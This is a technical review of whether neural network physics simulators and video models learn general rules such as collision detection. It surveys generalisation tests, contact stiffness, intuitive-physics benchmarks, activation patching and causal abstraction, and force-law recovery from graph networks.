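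Hitchcock and colleagues' disc simulators are closer to the Newtonian case. They receive only the present state, with coordinates given as numbers, and output accelerations, so they can't predict motion by extending a curve through a disc's past positions. They could still use other shortcuts, such as a smooth repulsion or rules that hold only in part of the box, because these need only the present state.

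### Following a rule or copying the nearest case

A network that has learned a general rule should be able to apply it to speeds it has never seen, whereas one that generalises case by case imitates the training examples that most resemble the new situation. The two are hard to tell apart on familiar data, so *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested video models outside their training range.

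Researchers generated simple videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, and a ball falling in an arc. For each scenario, they trained models of up to 310 million parameters on up to three million videos. The models saw three frames and generated the rest. For constant motion, the largest model had an average velocity error of 0.012 at speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the videos themselves. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. In all three scenarios, errors outside the range were at least about ten times those inside it, and larger models and more data did not reliably reduce them.

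For the collisions, the team left out certain combinations of the two balls' starting velocities. The model did well on missing combinations that were surrounded by training data and badly on those beyond its edge. By the laws of mechanics, the first ball's velocity after such a collision is

v₁′ = ((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

With the masses m₁ and m₂ fixed, the formula is a weighted sum of the velocities v₁ and v₂. A program that used it would be equally accurate inside and outside the training range. The model's behaviour is more consistent with interpolation between known cases than with use of the formula.

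Another experiment suggests that the model may copy similar training videos instead of applying a rule. Kang and colleagues trained it on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested it on slower ones. When all the training balls moved right, the slow balls in the generated videos kept moving right but tended to be too fast. When the team added mirror-image videos to the training set, some slow balls suddenly turned around. They suggest that the model had matched the slow ball to a reversed training video. If so, the match can't have been based on velocity alone, since a ball moving right at 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

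Colour seems to matter a great deal in that measure. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. In similar comparisons, it kept colour over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. However, colour and shape always went together in the training videos, so the data did not determine which of the two should persist.

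More varied training data helped the model handle new combinations of familiar objects. It was tested on scenes in which several objects fall and collide, using ten combinations of object types not used in training. Human judges found 67 per cent of the generated videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on six combinations, but only 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. We can't tell from this improvement which kind of generalisation the model used, because with 60 combinations the nearest training case is also much closer.

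A disc simulator that relied on remembered cases would have to match small neighbourhoods, such as two discs and their relative motion, rather than whole states, because an arrangement of 64 discs almost never recurs. Four numbers describe the two discs' relative position and velocity, and millions of training examples cover the common values densely. A network that interpolated smoothly between these cases, and did so in the same way throughout the box, would be very hard to distinguish from one that had learned the force law. The difference would matter mainly for rare events, such as unusually fast impacts or deep overlaps.

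### Why contact is hard to learn

Gravity changes smoothly with distance, but contact forces switch on abruptly. Suppose a perfectly rigid ball moves towards a wall at speed 1 and bounces back without losing energy. Its velocity one time step later is −1 if it reaches the wall during that step and 1 if it doesn't, and a tiny change in its starting position can change the outcome. If a network can't determine the position precisely enough to tell which will happen, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is between −1 and 1. When both outcomes are equally likely, that prediction is zero, which means the ball is predicted to stop in mid-air.

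The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate a jump with a very steep slope, which requires large or finely balanced parameters. Small errors in the input then become large errors in the output. With the disc simulators' spring stiffness of 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the distance between two overlapping discs changes the force by 1, about a tenth of a disc's weight. The same error would change the force by 100 if the stiffness were 100,000. At that stiffness, a resting disc would overlap its neighbour by only a ten-thousandth of a diameter, and a collision would last between one and two time steps instead of 14.

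Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, isolated the effect of stiffness by varying it in a conventional simulator and training networks on the results. Even for a simple system, greater stiffness made training much harder, and the networks needed more data and generalised less well. They warned that simulated tests with soft contacts can therefore be misleading about how well a method would work on rigid robots. The discs are a fairly easy test by this standard, because they are soft enough for each collision to spread over many steps.

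Kelsey Allen and colleagues titled their 2022 paper *Graph Network Simulators Can Learn Discontinuous, Rigid Contact Dynamics*, contradicting some researchers' earlier suggestion that neural networks can't learn rigid contact at all. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024), a study of robots made of rods and cables, takes it as established that graph networks can learn such contact and uses one to model contact with the ground. According to *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024), learned simulators can become more accurate than a conventional one fitted to the same real objects after learning from fairly few recorded trajectories.

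Contact is abrupt, which makes it hard but not impossible to learn. However, graph networks are usually given links between nearby parts, so their success is weaker evidence that a transformer without those links will learn to find contacts.

### Chains of collisions

Video models sometimes let one ball pass straight through another, possibly even when they have learned a collision rule. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*. If one ball hits a second and the second then hits a third, a model has to work out the first collision before the next. A model that generates all frames together may not have enough successive steps of computation for a long chain of collisions, even if it handles single collisions well.

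The team trained models on videos of identical balls bouncing in a box without friction. Some models generated all frames jointly and others generated four frames at a time, in order. To score a frame, the team took the balls' positions and velocities from five frames earlier in the same generated video, simulated the true physics from there and measured how far the generated balls were from the simulated ones. The score therefore doesn't penalise a model for an earlier error if the balls have moved correctly since. The table gives the average error for models of 217 million parameters.

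| Balls | Order of generation | 25 frames | 49 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All together | 0.220 | 0.246 |
| 1 | Four at a time | 0.201 | 0.220 |
| 5 | All together | 0.799 | 1.055 |
| 5 | Four at a time | 0.664 | 0.739 |

With five balls, the joint model's error grew by 32 per cent in the longer videos, and the step-by-step model's by 11 per cent. With one ball, the two kinds of model differed little. The error of a larger step-by-step model did not grow at all. Adding layers also helped more than widening them, which fits the explanation, since layers run one after another. Balls passed through each other under both methods, but much more often when the model generated all frames jointly.

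A ball that passes through another therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a collision rule. Long chains can't explain all of the difficulty, though, because even the step-by-step models had errors about three times larger with five balls than with one. The rest may come from the collisions themselves or from keeping track of several objects.

This explanation doesn't apply to a disc simulator, because each step depends only on the discs that overlap at that moment, and a rollout computes a chain of collisions in order. If one disc passes through another, the error is in the simulator's single-step predictions.

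### Recognising impossible events

Researchers can show a model possible and impossible events and see whether it can tell them apart, instead of asking it to generate motion. The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. For a video model, researchers usually measure surprise as prediction error. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption that if a model's predictions reflect real physics, possible videos should surprise it less than impossible ones.

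In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) at Meta apply this idea to realistic scenes. One of the four principles they test is solidity, which means that objects can't pass through each other. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way. The ball should hit the brick and change course if the brick is there, and otherwise roll on. The four videos in each set combine both situations with both outcomes, so a model can't succeed just by preferring one kind of movement.

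The table compares scores on this benchmark with those on its simpler predecessor, IntPhys. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The model scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues report the best of several runs. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well current models would do.

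Whether V-JEPA seems to understand physics depends heavily on the test. The model predicts its own internal representations of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) concluded from results on IntPhys and two other benchmarks that this kind of prediction is enough to develop an understanding of intuitive physics. On the newer IntPhys 2, the same kind of model did little better than chance.

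But the low score doesn't show that V-JEPA failed to learn that objects are solid. Every scene in IntPhys 2 hides something from view, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks, and some of the models process only 16 frames at a time. A model that no longer represents a hidden brick can't detect that the ball has passed through it. High scores are also ambiguous. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that benchmark results alone can't fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow changes over time.

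### What success and failure would mean for the discs

The contact rule for discs doesn't depend on how fast they move, how tightly they are packed or how many there are. If a disc simulator became much less accurate when one of these changed, that would be evidence against it having learned a general rule. If it stayed accurate, that would rule out some alternatives, such as a rule that works only for slow discs near the floor. It would not show whether an attention head or an MLP tests for contact, or whether the network uses a steep but smooth repulsion instead. A realistic energy curve is even weaker evidence, since large errors in the contact forces barely change the total energy.

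A failure doesn't prove that a network lacks the rule, because it can apply the right test to every pair and still fail when the surroundings change. Suppose a disc's attention head gives a touching disc a score of 3, every distant disc a score of −6, and the disc itself a score of 0. With 64 discs in the box, a lone touching neighbour receives 95 per cent of the attention. With about 2,000 discs, it receives only 77 per cent, because the small weights on distant discs add up. The head scores each pair as before, but later layers receive a weaker signal than they did in training.

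A larger box can cause a different error if a head relies on squared positions that the network approximates with straight segments. Beyond the edge of the training box, the last segment continues straight while the true square curves upwards. One diameter outside the old wall, each squared position is too small by about 1. For two discs there, the squared distance comes out too small by about 2, so discs whose centres are as much as 1.7 diameters apart would seem to overlap. The network would predict collisions between discs that aren't touching, even if its contact test had been accurate everywhere in the original box.

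A failure is more informative when each input value appeared in training but the combination did not. Discs that fall from the top of the box reach about 16 diameters per second near the floor, so the training data includes high downward speeds, but only low in the box. If the network mispredicted a collision between discs falling at 10 diameters per second near the top, unfamiliar values could not be the reason, and the failure would suggest that what it learned about contact depends on height.

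## Which experiments would show that the network uses collision detection?

To find out whether a disc simulator relies on a contact test, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure how the predicted acceleration changes. Hitchcock and colleagues did not test any single head this way in either study. These methods come mostly from research on language models, but they suit disc simulators well because the networks are small, the correct acceleration is known for every state, and a researcher can move one disc by a hundredth of a diameter without changing anything else.

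### Removing a head

The simplest test is to ablate one attention head by overwriting its output and check how much worse the predictions become. The result depends on what replaces the output.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. In a disc simulator, a head also outputs zero when it gives all its attention to the null position, so zero ablation holds a collision detection head in the state it should be in when a disc touches nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero usually has no special meaning for a network.

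Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many states. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled in general, but it looks like a poor choice for discs. Suppose a head is active four fifths of the time and its values contain the positions of neighbouring discs. Its average output then resembles the signal for a contact, at four-fifths strength, with a disc somewhere in the lower middle of the box. Every disc would receive this signal, even one falling freely near the top.

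Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output for a disc in another, randomly chosen state. The network produces such outputs in normal use, but a disc at the left wall might receive the position of a neighbour 20 diameters away. This would probably make the prediction worse whether or not the head tests for contact.

Zero ablation is therefore the best of the three for a first look, especially if the researcher measures the error separately for discs that touch and discs that don't. It can show that the predictions depend on a head, but not what the head contributes. Removing a head that tests for contact should increase the error only for touching discs, but so should removing a head that passes on the position of a close neighbour, since the network needs that position to compute a contact force.

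### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces a head's output with one from a carefully chosen second input. It takes four steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect.
2. Run the network on one of them, the source, and save its internal activations.
3. Run the network on the other, the destination, but overwrite the activation of interest with the saved one.
4. Compare the result with the outputs of the two unaltered runs.

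Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run makes the model favour "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Copying activations from the parts of the model that handle English grammar has no effect, because the grammar is the same in both prompts. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the parts that represent the language.

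To test whether a head's output is enough to produce a contact force, a researcher can copy it from a run in which two discs touch into one in which they don't. Copying in the other direction tests whether the force depends on that output. The table shows why the two tests can give different results when two heads both carry a contact signal.

| How the MLP uses the two heads | Copy one head from the touching run into the separated run | Copy one head from the separated run into the touching run |
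|---|---|---|
| Predicts a push only if both signal contact | No push appears | The push disappears |
| Predicts a push if either signals contact | The push appears | The push remains |
| Adds up their contributions | Half the push appears | Half the push remains |

A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence. If the network needs two signals at once, either head alone would appear to do nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, states that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that doesn't follow in this case.

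Copying a head's output normally affects everything that comes after it. A variant called path patching sends the copied output to only one later part of the network and the original output to the rest. This could show whether a collision detection head in the second layer affects the prediction directly or through another head in the fourth layer.

### Matching the network to a stated algorithm

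In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced causal abstraction, which uses the same kind of copying to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. A researcher writes down an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others by a fixed rule, and proposes where the network stores each one. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input (the base) but gives one variable the value it has on another input (the source). They then make the corresponding swap inside the network and check whether its output matches the algorithm's.

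*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires the network and algorithm to agree for every pair of base and source inputs before the full claim holds. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to measure how closely the two match. For a disc simulator, a researcher would also have to decide how close counts as agreement, such as an acceleration within 1 of the algorithm's.

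Interchange interventions can distinguish algorithms that always make the same predictions. The two algorithms below compute the contact acceleration for discs at rest relative to each other, with contact distance D = 1 and spring stiffness k = 1000.

**Test, then multiply:** x = D − d; t = 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0; acceleration = t × k × x

**Rectified overlap:** o = max(0, D − d); acceleration = k × o

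Both algorithms contain a contact test, and they give the same output at every distance. They differ after a swap in which the base has discs 1.02 apart and the source has discs 0.98 apart. Putting the source's t into the first algorithm turns the test on but leaves x at −0.02, so the acceleration is −20 and the discs attract each other. Putting the source's o into the second gives +20, an ordinary push. The training data contain no attraction between discs, so a network that predicted attraction after such a swap would provide strong evidence of a separate contact variable.

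### A near-miss experiment

The following proposed experiment uses the constants from Hitchcock and colleagues' 2025 study but was not part of that study. In a state with all 64 discs, the experimenter chooses two, A and B, that are well away from the walls and the other discs, then gives them the same velocity and places their centres 0.98 apart. The damping force is zero because their velocities are equal, so A's contact acceleration is 1000 × 0.02 = 20. Over one step of 0.005, this changes A's velocity by 0.1. The experimenter then moves only B, so that the distance is 1.02 and the contact acceleration is 0.

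If the unaltered network doesn't predict roughly 20 and 0 for these two states, it has no sharp contact rule to locate. If it does predict those values, the researcher copies a candidate head's output for A from the touching run into the separated run and measures A's predicted acceleration.

A's own position and velocity are the same in both runs, so every difference in A's residual stream arrives through attention. Copying the outputs of all 32 heads for A must therefore produce exactly the prediction of the touching run, whatever the network computes. This is a good check of the code, but not evidence for collision detection. The evidence depends on how few heads are enough to reproduce that prediction, and whether they are the ones that attend to touching discs. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80 per cent of a model's performance with 1 per cent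 of its components than 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

Copying a head's whole output doesn't reveal what the head does either, because the prediction is about 20 whether the head tests for contact or only passes on B's position. If it tests for contact, the copy contains the result, and if it only passes on B's position, the copy contains the position 0.98 away, and an MLP that tests for contact will find an overlap.

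The researcher can distinguish them by copying the attention weights and the values separately. "Weights only" in the table combines the weights from the touching run with the values from the separated run, and "values only" does the reverse. The figures are A's predicted acceleration at a distance of 1.02. Except in the last row, they are based on the assumption that all information about B reaches A through this one head.

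| How the network might work | No copying | Whole output | Weights only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head tests for contact, and an MLP computes the depth from B's position | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| The head selects all near discs, and an MLP tests for contact using B's position | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The head's weights measure distance, and an MLP tests for contact using the weights | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
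| Smooth force, no contact test | 1.25 | 20 | 20 or 1.25 | 1.25 or 20 |
| The head tests for contact only low in the box, and the pair is near the top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −20 comes from the test-then-multiply algorithm. A real MLP would never have received this combination in training, so its output could be far from −20. Even so, a clear change would distinguish this head from one that selects all near discs, because that head's weights are almost the same at 0.98 and 1.02.

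The smooth force in the table is the one described earlier, which doubles with every hundredth of a diameter as the discs approach. Either the weights or the values could carry the distance, so two results are possible in each of the last two columns. Two distances are not enough to rule out a smooth force, because the difference between 0 and 1.25 could be an ordinary prediction error. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with source distances from 0.95 to 1.05. When the output is copied from 1.01, a network with a sharp contact test still predicts about 0, while the smooth force gives 2.5, rising to 5 at 1.00.

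If the test works only low in the box, the same head should produce the results in the table's first row when the pair is low and have no effect when the pair is near the top. The network may still predict contacts near the top correctly by using other heads. So the experiment has to place the pair at several heights, both in free fall and at rest.

By the second layer, B's vector may already contain the result of a contact test, in which case copying the values would carry over that result rather than B's position. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, before moving to single heads. Copying B's residual stream after each layer would show when it begins to carry information that changes A's prediction.

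The experiments should measure the predicted acceleration along the line between the two discs' centres. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes-or-no measure can miss a part of the network that contributes but doesn't cross the threshold alone. For instance, a head that supplies 5 of the 20 units might seem irrelevant if the experiment only recorded whether the discs bounce apart.

### Controls

Moving B from 0.98 to 1.02 changes both its position and whether it touches A. Moving it from 1.02 to 1.06 changes its position by the same amount, but the discs are apart both times. Copying a head's output from the run at 1.02 into the run at 1.06 should therefore leave the prediction near 0.

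Researchers could compare two pairs of discs whose centres are the same distance apart, with only one pair in contact. This requires discs of different sizes, so they would need to train a new network on discs of two sizes and give it each disc's diameter as an input. Two discs of diameter 1 don't touch when their centres are 1.02 apart. If one of them has a diameter of 1.08 instead, the contact distance is 1.04 and they overlap by 0.02. An attention head that tests for contact would give different weights in the two cases, whereas one that only measures the distance between centres would give the same weight.

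The experiment should also copy the outputs of other heads in the same layers, chosen at random from those with low collision detection scores. If this produces just as much acceleration, attention to touching discs does not explain a head's effect.

**Moving pairs.** At an overlap of 0.02, the contact acceleration is 30 if the discs approach each other at a relative speed of 1, and 10 if they separate at that speed. A contact test should give the same result in both cases. A faster pair can show whether the head responds to collisions before they happen. Discs 1.02 apart that approach at a speed of 10 will overlap by 0.03 after one step, but their contact acceleration during that step is 0.

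If A has a neighbour on each side, both overlapping it by 0.02, the two forces cancel and A's contact acceleration is 0, just as when it touches nothing. A head that outputs the total force could not distinguish these states, but a head that tests for contact should. Piles also need separate experiments, because a head that works for one contact may not work for four.

### Heads that cover for each other

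The disc simulators have about ten collision detection heads each, so removing one may have little effect even if the network depends on collision detection. In language models, researchers have found backup heads that take over a task when another head stops working. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a 2023 study of these heads found that they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If one head normally supplied the entire acceleration of 20 and the others replaced 70 per cent of it, removing that head would reduce the predicted acceleration only to 14.

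The remedy is to remove or patch heads in groups. Ten heads have 1,024 possible subsets, few enough to test them all in a network this small. If the force remains when any one head is removed but disappears when two particular heads are removed together, those two probably duplicate each other. If it shrinks a little with each removal, it is more likely that the heads' contributions add up or that each head handles different neighbours. Removing the same number of other heads would show how much damage to expect from any ablation of that size.

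Some heads may work against the others. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads in language models that consistently make the model's performance worse. A circuit that omits these heads can match or exceed the full model's performance even if it also lacks some of the helpful parts, so it can seem complete when it isn't. They call this an unsolved problem. A disc simulator could have heads that cancel false contact signals, and a researcher who tested only touching pairs would miss them.

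Redundancy makes it harder to tell which head detects collisions, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network as a whole lacks collision detection, since a simulator that tests for contact in three places still detects collisions.

### States that training never produces

Patching can put a network into a state that no real input would cause, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that different ways of patching can lead to different conclusions about the same model. They also found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input cause abnormal behaviour, which they suspect makes the conclusions unreliable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, lists the same limitation and mentions zero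 ablation in particular.

Zero is a normal output for a collision detection head when a disc touches nothing, but it may be very unusual for a disc deep in the pile. Copying only the weights deliberately creates an impossible state, in which A has a contact signal from a disc too far away to touch it. The near-miss design keeps the disturbance small by moving a single disc by 0.04. Some disturbance remains because later heads still receive B's position at 1.02 after an earlier head's output has been copied from the 0.98 case.

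One safeguard is to check whether the patched vectors lie within the range that the network produces on ordinary states. Another is to try the experiment on a network whose algorithm is known. "Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks" (2021) describes how to train a network with interchange interventions so that its internal parts act as an algorithm's variables. Researchers could use this method to train one disc simulator to contain a contact test and another to compute a smooth force. If the experiment gives the same result on both, its results on an ordinary simulator are weak evidence for or against collision detection.

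### More than one algorithm may fit

Even a successful experiment may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the units in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average.

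They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where interchange interventions gave perfect agreement. They found 159 such matches, with some for each algorithm. So perfect interchange accuracy did not establish which algorithm the network used, or where.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

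These networks performed very simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be different in large models. XOR has only four basic inputs, so many algorithms can reproduce it. A contact rule has to work over a continuous range of distances, speeds and positions, so researchers have many more chances to rule out a wrong candidate. But some ambiguity is likely to remain, as with the two algorithms that differ only under an interchange intervention.

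Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A variable such as "these discs touch" may be spread across several units, so researchers apply an alignment map, a reversible transformation of a layer's activations, then swap some of the transformed numbers and reverse the transformation. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, allowing arbitrarily complicated maps makes it possible to match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves it.

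One assumption is that each internal state identifies the input that caused it. A complicated enough map can then, in effect, work out the input from the state, carry out the algorithm itself and select an internal state that leads to the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

In their experiments, this happened even in untrained networks. One task was to identify who receives something in a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to". With a complicated map, the interchange accuracy on this task reached 100 per cent for language models with random parameters. The accuracy with linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

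Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem shows a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one experiment, their most powerful maps stayed at about 50 per cent for one algorithm, probably because the maps were still too simple. The theorem concerns networks that choose among fixed answers, so it doesn't directly cover a disc simulator, which outputs continuous accelerations, but a flexible map could mislead researchers there too.

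Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps may activate normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues responded in part that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. For researchers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every part of the network and justify any omission. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, since a circuit with one extra unit might be the right one.

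For the discs, researchers could reduce the risk by stating the algorithm in advance, allowing only linear maps and testing those maps on held-out states. The same procedure should also fail on an untrained simulator. Several explanations could survive these tests, which would be acceptable if they all included a variable that switches at the contact distance and affects the predicted acceleration. They might differ on which heads compute the variable, but they would all imply that the network detects collisions. If one surviving explanation instead used a smooth force with no such variable, the question would remain open.

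## Have physical rules been found in other networks trained on numerical states?

Researchers have found physical rules in a few other networks trained on numerical states. They have recovered force laws from graph networks, including one law with a distance threshold much like a contact test, but the design of those networks made it almost inevitable that they would compute a force for each pair of objects. The evidence from ordinary transformers is weaker or concerns simpler rules.

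### A weight on a spring

A weight bobbing on a spring is a simple harmonic oscillator. Its position x and velocity v obey

rate of change of x = v

rate of change of v = −ω₀² x − 2γ v

where ω₀ sets how fast it oscillates and γ how strongly friction damps the motion. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers of different sizes to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones, at first without damping. The frequency and the time step Δt varied from one series to the next, so a network had to infer them, or something equivalent, from the series itself.

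Several standard methods can calculate the next state, and each produces a characteristic quantity along the way. Kantamneni and colleagues call this an intermediate, a quantity the network uses in its computation that is neither its input nor its output. The table gives the intermediates of the three methods they compared, where the matrix A contains the coefficients of the two equations above. The last two columns show the position each method predicts for an oscillator with ω₀ = 1 that starts from rest at x = 1.

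| Method | Intermediate | After a step of 0.5 | After a step of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep (simplest version) | AΔt | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Taylor expansion (up to the third power) | powers of AΔt | 0.875 | −3.500 |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) | 0.878 | −0.990 |

Multiplying the current state by the matrix exponential gives the exact next state for a step of any length, while the other two methods are approximations for short steps.

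To decide which method a network uses, the team set four criteria:

1. The network's activations encode the intermediate, so a probe can read it.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the activations to match a different value of the intermediate changes the output as the method predicts.

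They treat the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. Calling the third causal seems generous, because it involves no intervention.

They first tried the criteria on an easier task, predicting y = wx from earlier pairs of x and y with the same w. A network could compute w first, or it could use x₁ and y₁ to predict the next y directly as (x₂/x₁) × y₁. When the team altered the activations of 25 networks to represent w = 0.5, four gave the outputs expected for 0.5, five did so partly and 16 did not. Networks that encoded the square of w gave some outputs that matched 0.5 and others that matched −0.5.

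The next table shows the results for the oscillator, with those for damped oscillators in brackets.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding of the intermediate | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.54) |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.44) |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.16) |
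| Share of networks with a successful intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with values calculated from the intermediate alone. This counted as a success if the network still predicted better than a guess, which is a low bar. The matrix exponential succeeded in 18 of the 25 networks and was the most successful of the three intermediates by about a factor of ten. In two networks, the team also recalculated the activations for a different time step and checked whether the predictions changed to match, and the matrix exponential again did best. They suspect that the other two intermediates are readable only because they are mathematically related to the matrix exponential, since artificial activations built from it alone gave similar scores for the other two.

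This is good evidence that the networks store numbers from this matrix and use them to predict. It is weaker evidence for the method as such, because the competing methods could hardly have won. Time steps ranged up to a full oscillation, so the average step was half an oscillation, and at that length both approximations fail badly. A stronger competitor would have been a rule that uses the last two positions:

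next x = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) × present x − previous x

This rule is exact for an undamped oscillator at any step length, and it also works for v. It requires only one number from the network, cos(ω₀Δt), which is also an entry in the matrix exponential. A network that used this rule could therefore do well on all four criteria. The team acknowledge that their networks may combine the matrix exponential with other methods, but they did not test for this rule.

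The evidence is much weaker for damped springs. All three intermediates together explain less than a quarter of the variation in the activations, and the team report no intervention results. They suggest that the networks may use a method outside their list, or that decaying motion can be predicted less precisely. Surprisingly, networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they settle could also predict heavily damped springs, which return to rest without oscillating. These networks presumably learned a method that covers both cases, but the team don't identify it.

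Later work on other networks gives further reason for caution. Méloux and colleagues found ambiguity in small logic networks, so the success of one candidate doesn't rule out others. Liu and colleagues' results on orbits suggest that the method a network uses may depend on how many past positions it receives. Sutter and colleagues' objection to complicated maps applies less here because the oscillator study used linear probes.

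### Force laws in graph networks

In a graph network, a learned function takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages sent to each particle, and a second learned function turns the sum into that particle's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration. But ordinary training doesn't require the messages to be forces. If each message has 100 numbers, it can contain a mixture of other information from which the second function computes the force.

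*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight particles under several force laws, and limited the networks' messages to make them readable. One version, the bottleneck, limited each message to as many numbers as the space had dimensions. Two others kept 100 numbers per message but added a penalty during training. The L1 penalty grows with the size of the numbers and pushes unnecessary ones towards zero, while the KL penalty pushes messages towards a fixed probability distribution.

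A small message has to be a force because the network adds messages together. In one dimension, suppose each message is the cube of the force. Two neighbours that pull with forces of 1 and 3 send messages of 1 and 27, which add up to 28. Two neighbours that each pull with a force of 2.41 send 14 each, which also adds up to 28. The total force is 4 in the first case and 4.82 in the second, but the second function receives 28 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. To avoid this, the message must be proportional to the force, apart from an added constant. In two or three dimensions, the message can also be a rotated or stretched version of the force.

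The results largely agree with this argument. The team took the two or three message components that varied most and fit them as linear combinations of the true force components. The table gives the R² of these fits for some of their simulations.

| Force | Standard, 100 numbers | Bottleneck | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
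| 1/r², two dimensions | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, three dimensions | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

In Cranmer and colleagues' results, the bottleneck networks match or beat the L1 networks in seven of eight simulations, and the L1 networks fail completely on charges, although the paper describes the L1 networks as having the highest correlations. The low values for the standard network don't prove that it has no representation of force, because the comparison leaves out at least 97 of its 100 message components.

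The team then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the most important message component. They let the search combine masses, charges, positions, displacements and distances using arithmetic, powers, comparisons and an IF function, and favoured formulas that gained a lot of accuracy for little added complexity. Studying one function at a time keeps the search manageable. If two functions each have a billion candidate formulas, there are two billion to try separately but 10¹⁸ combinations to try together.

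The search recovered many of the correct laws, though not all, and it failed more often when the messages were not compact. The most relevant success for collision detection involves a force that is zero when two particles are less than 2 apart and equals r² beyond that distance. The search found

message ≈ IF(r > 2, 0.15 r Δy + 0.19 r Δx, 0) − 0.038

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the particles. The formula has the correct form and the correct threshold. The force switches off at short range, whereas a contact force switches on, but both rules compare a distance with a fixed number.

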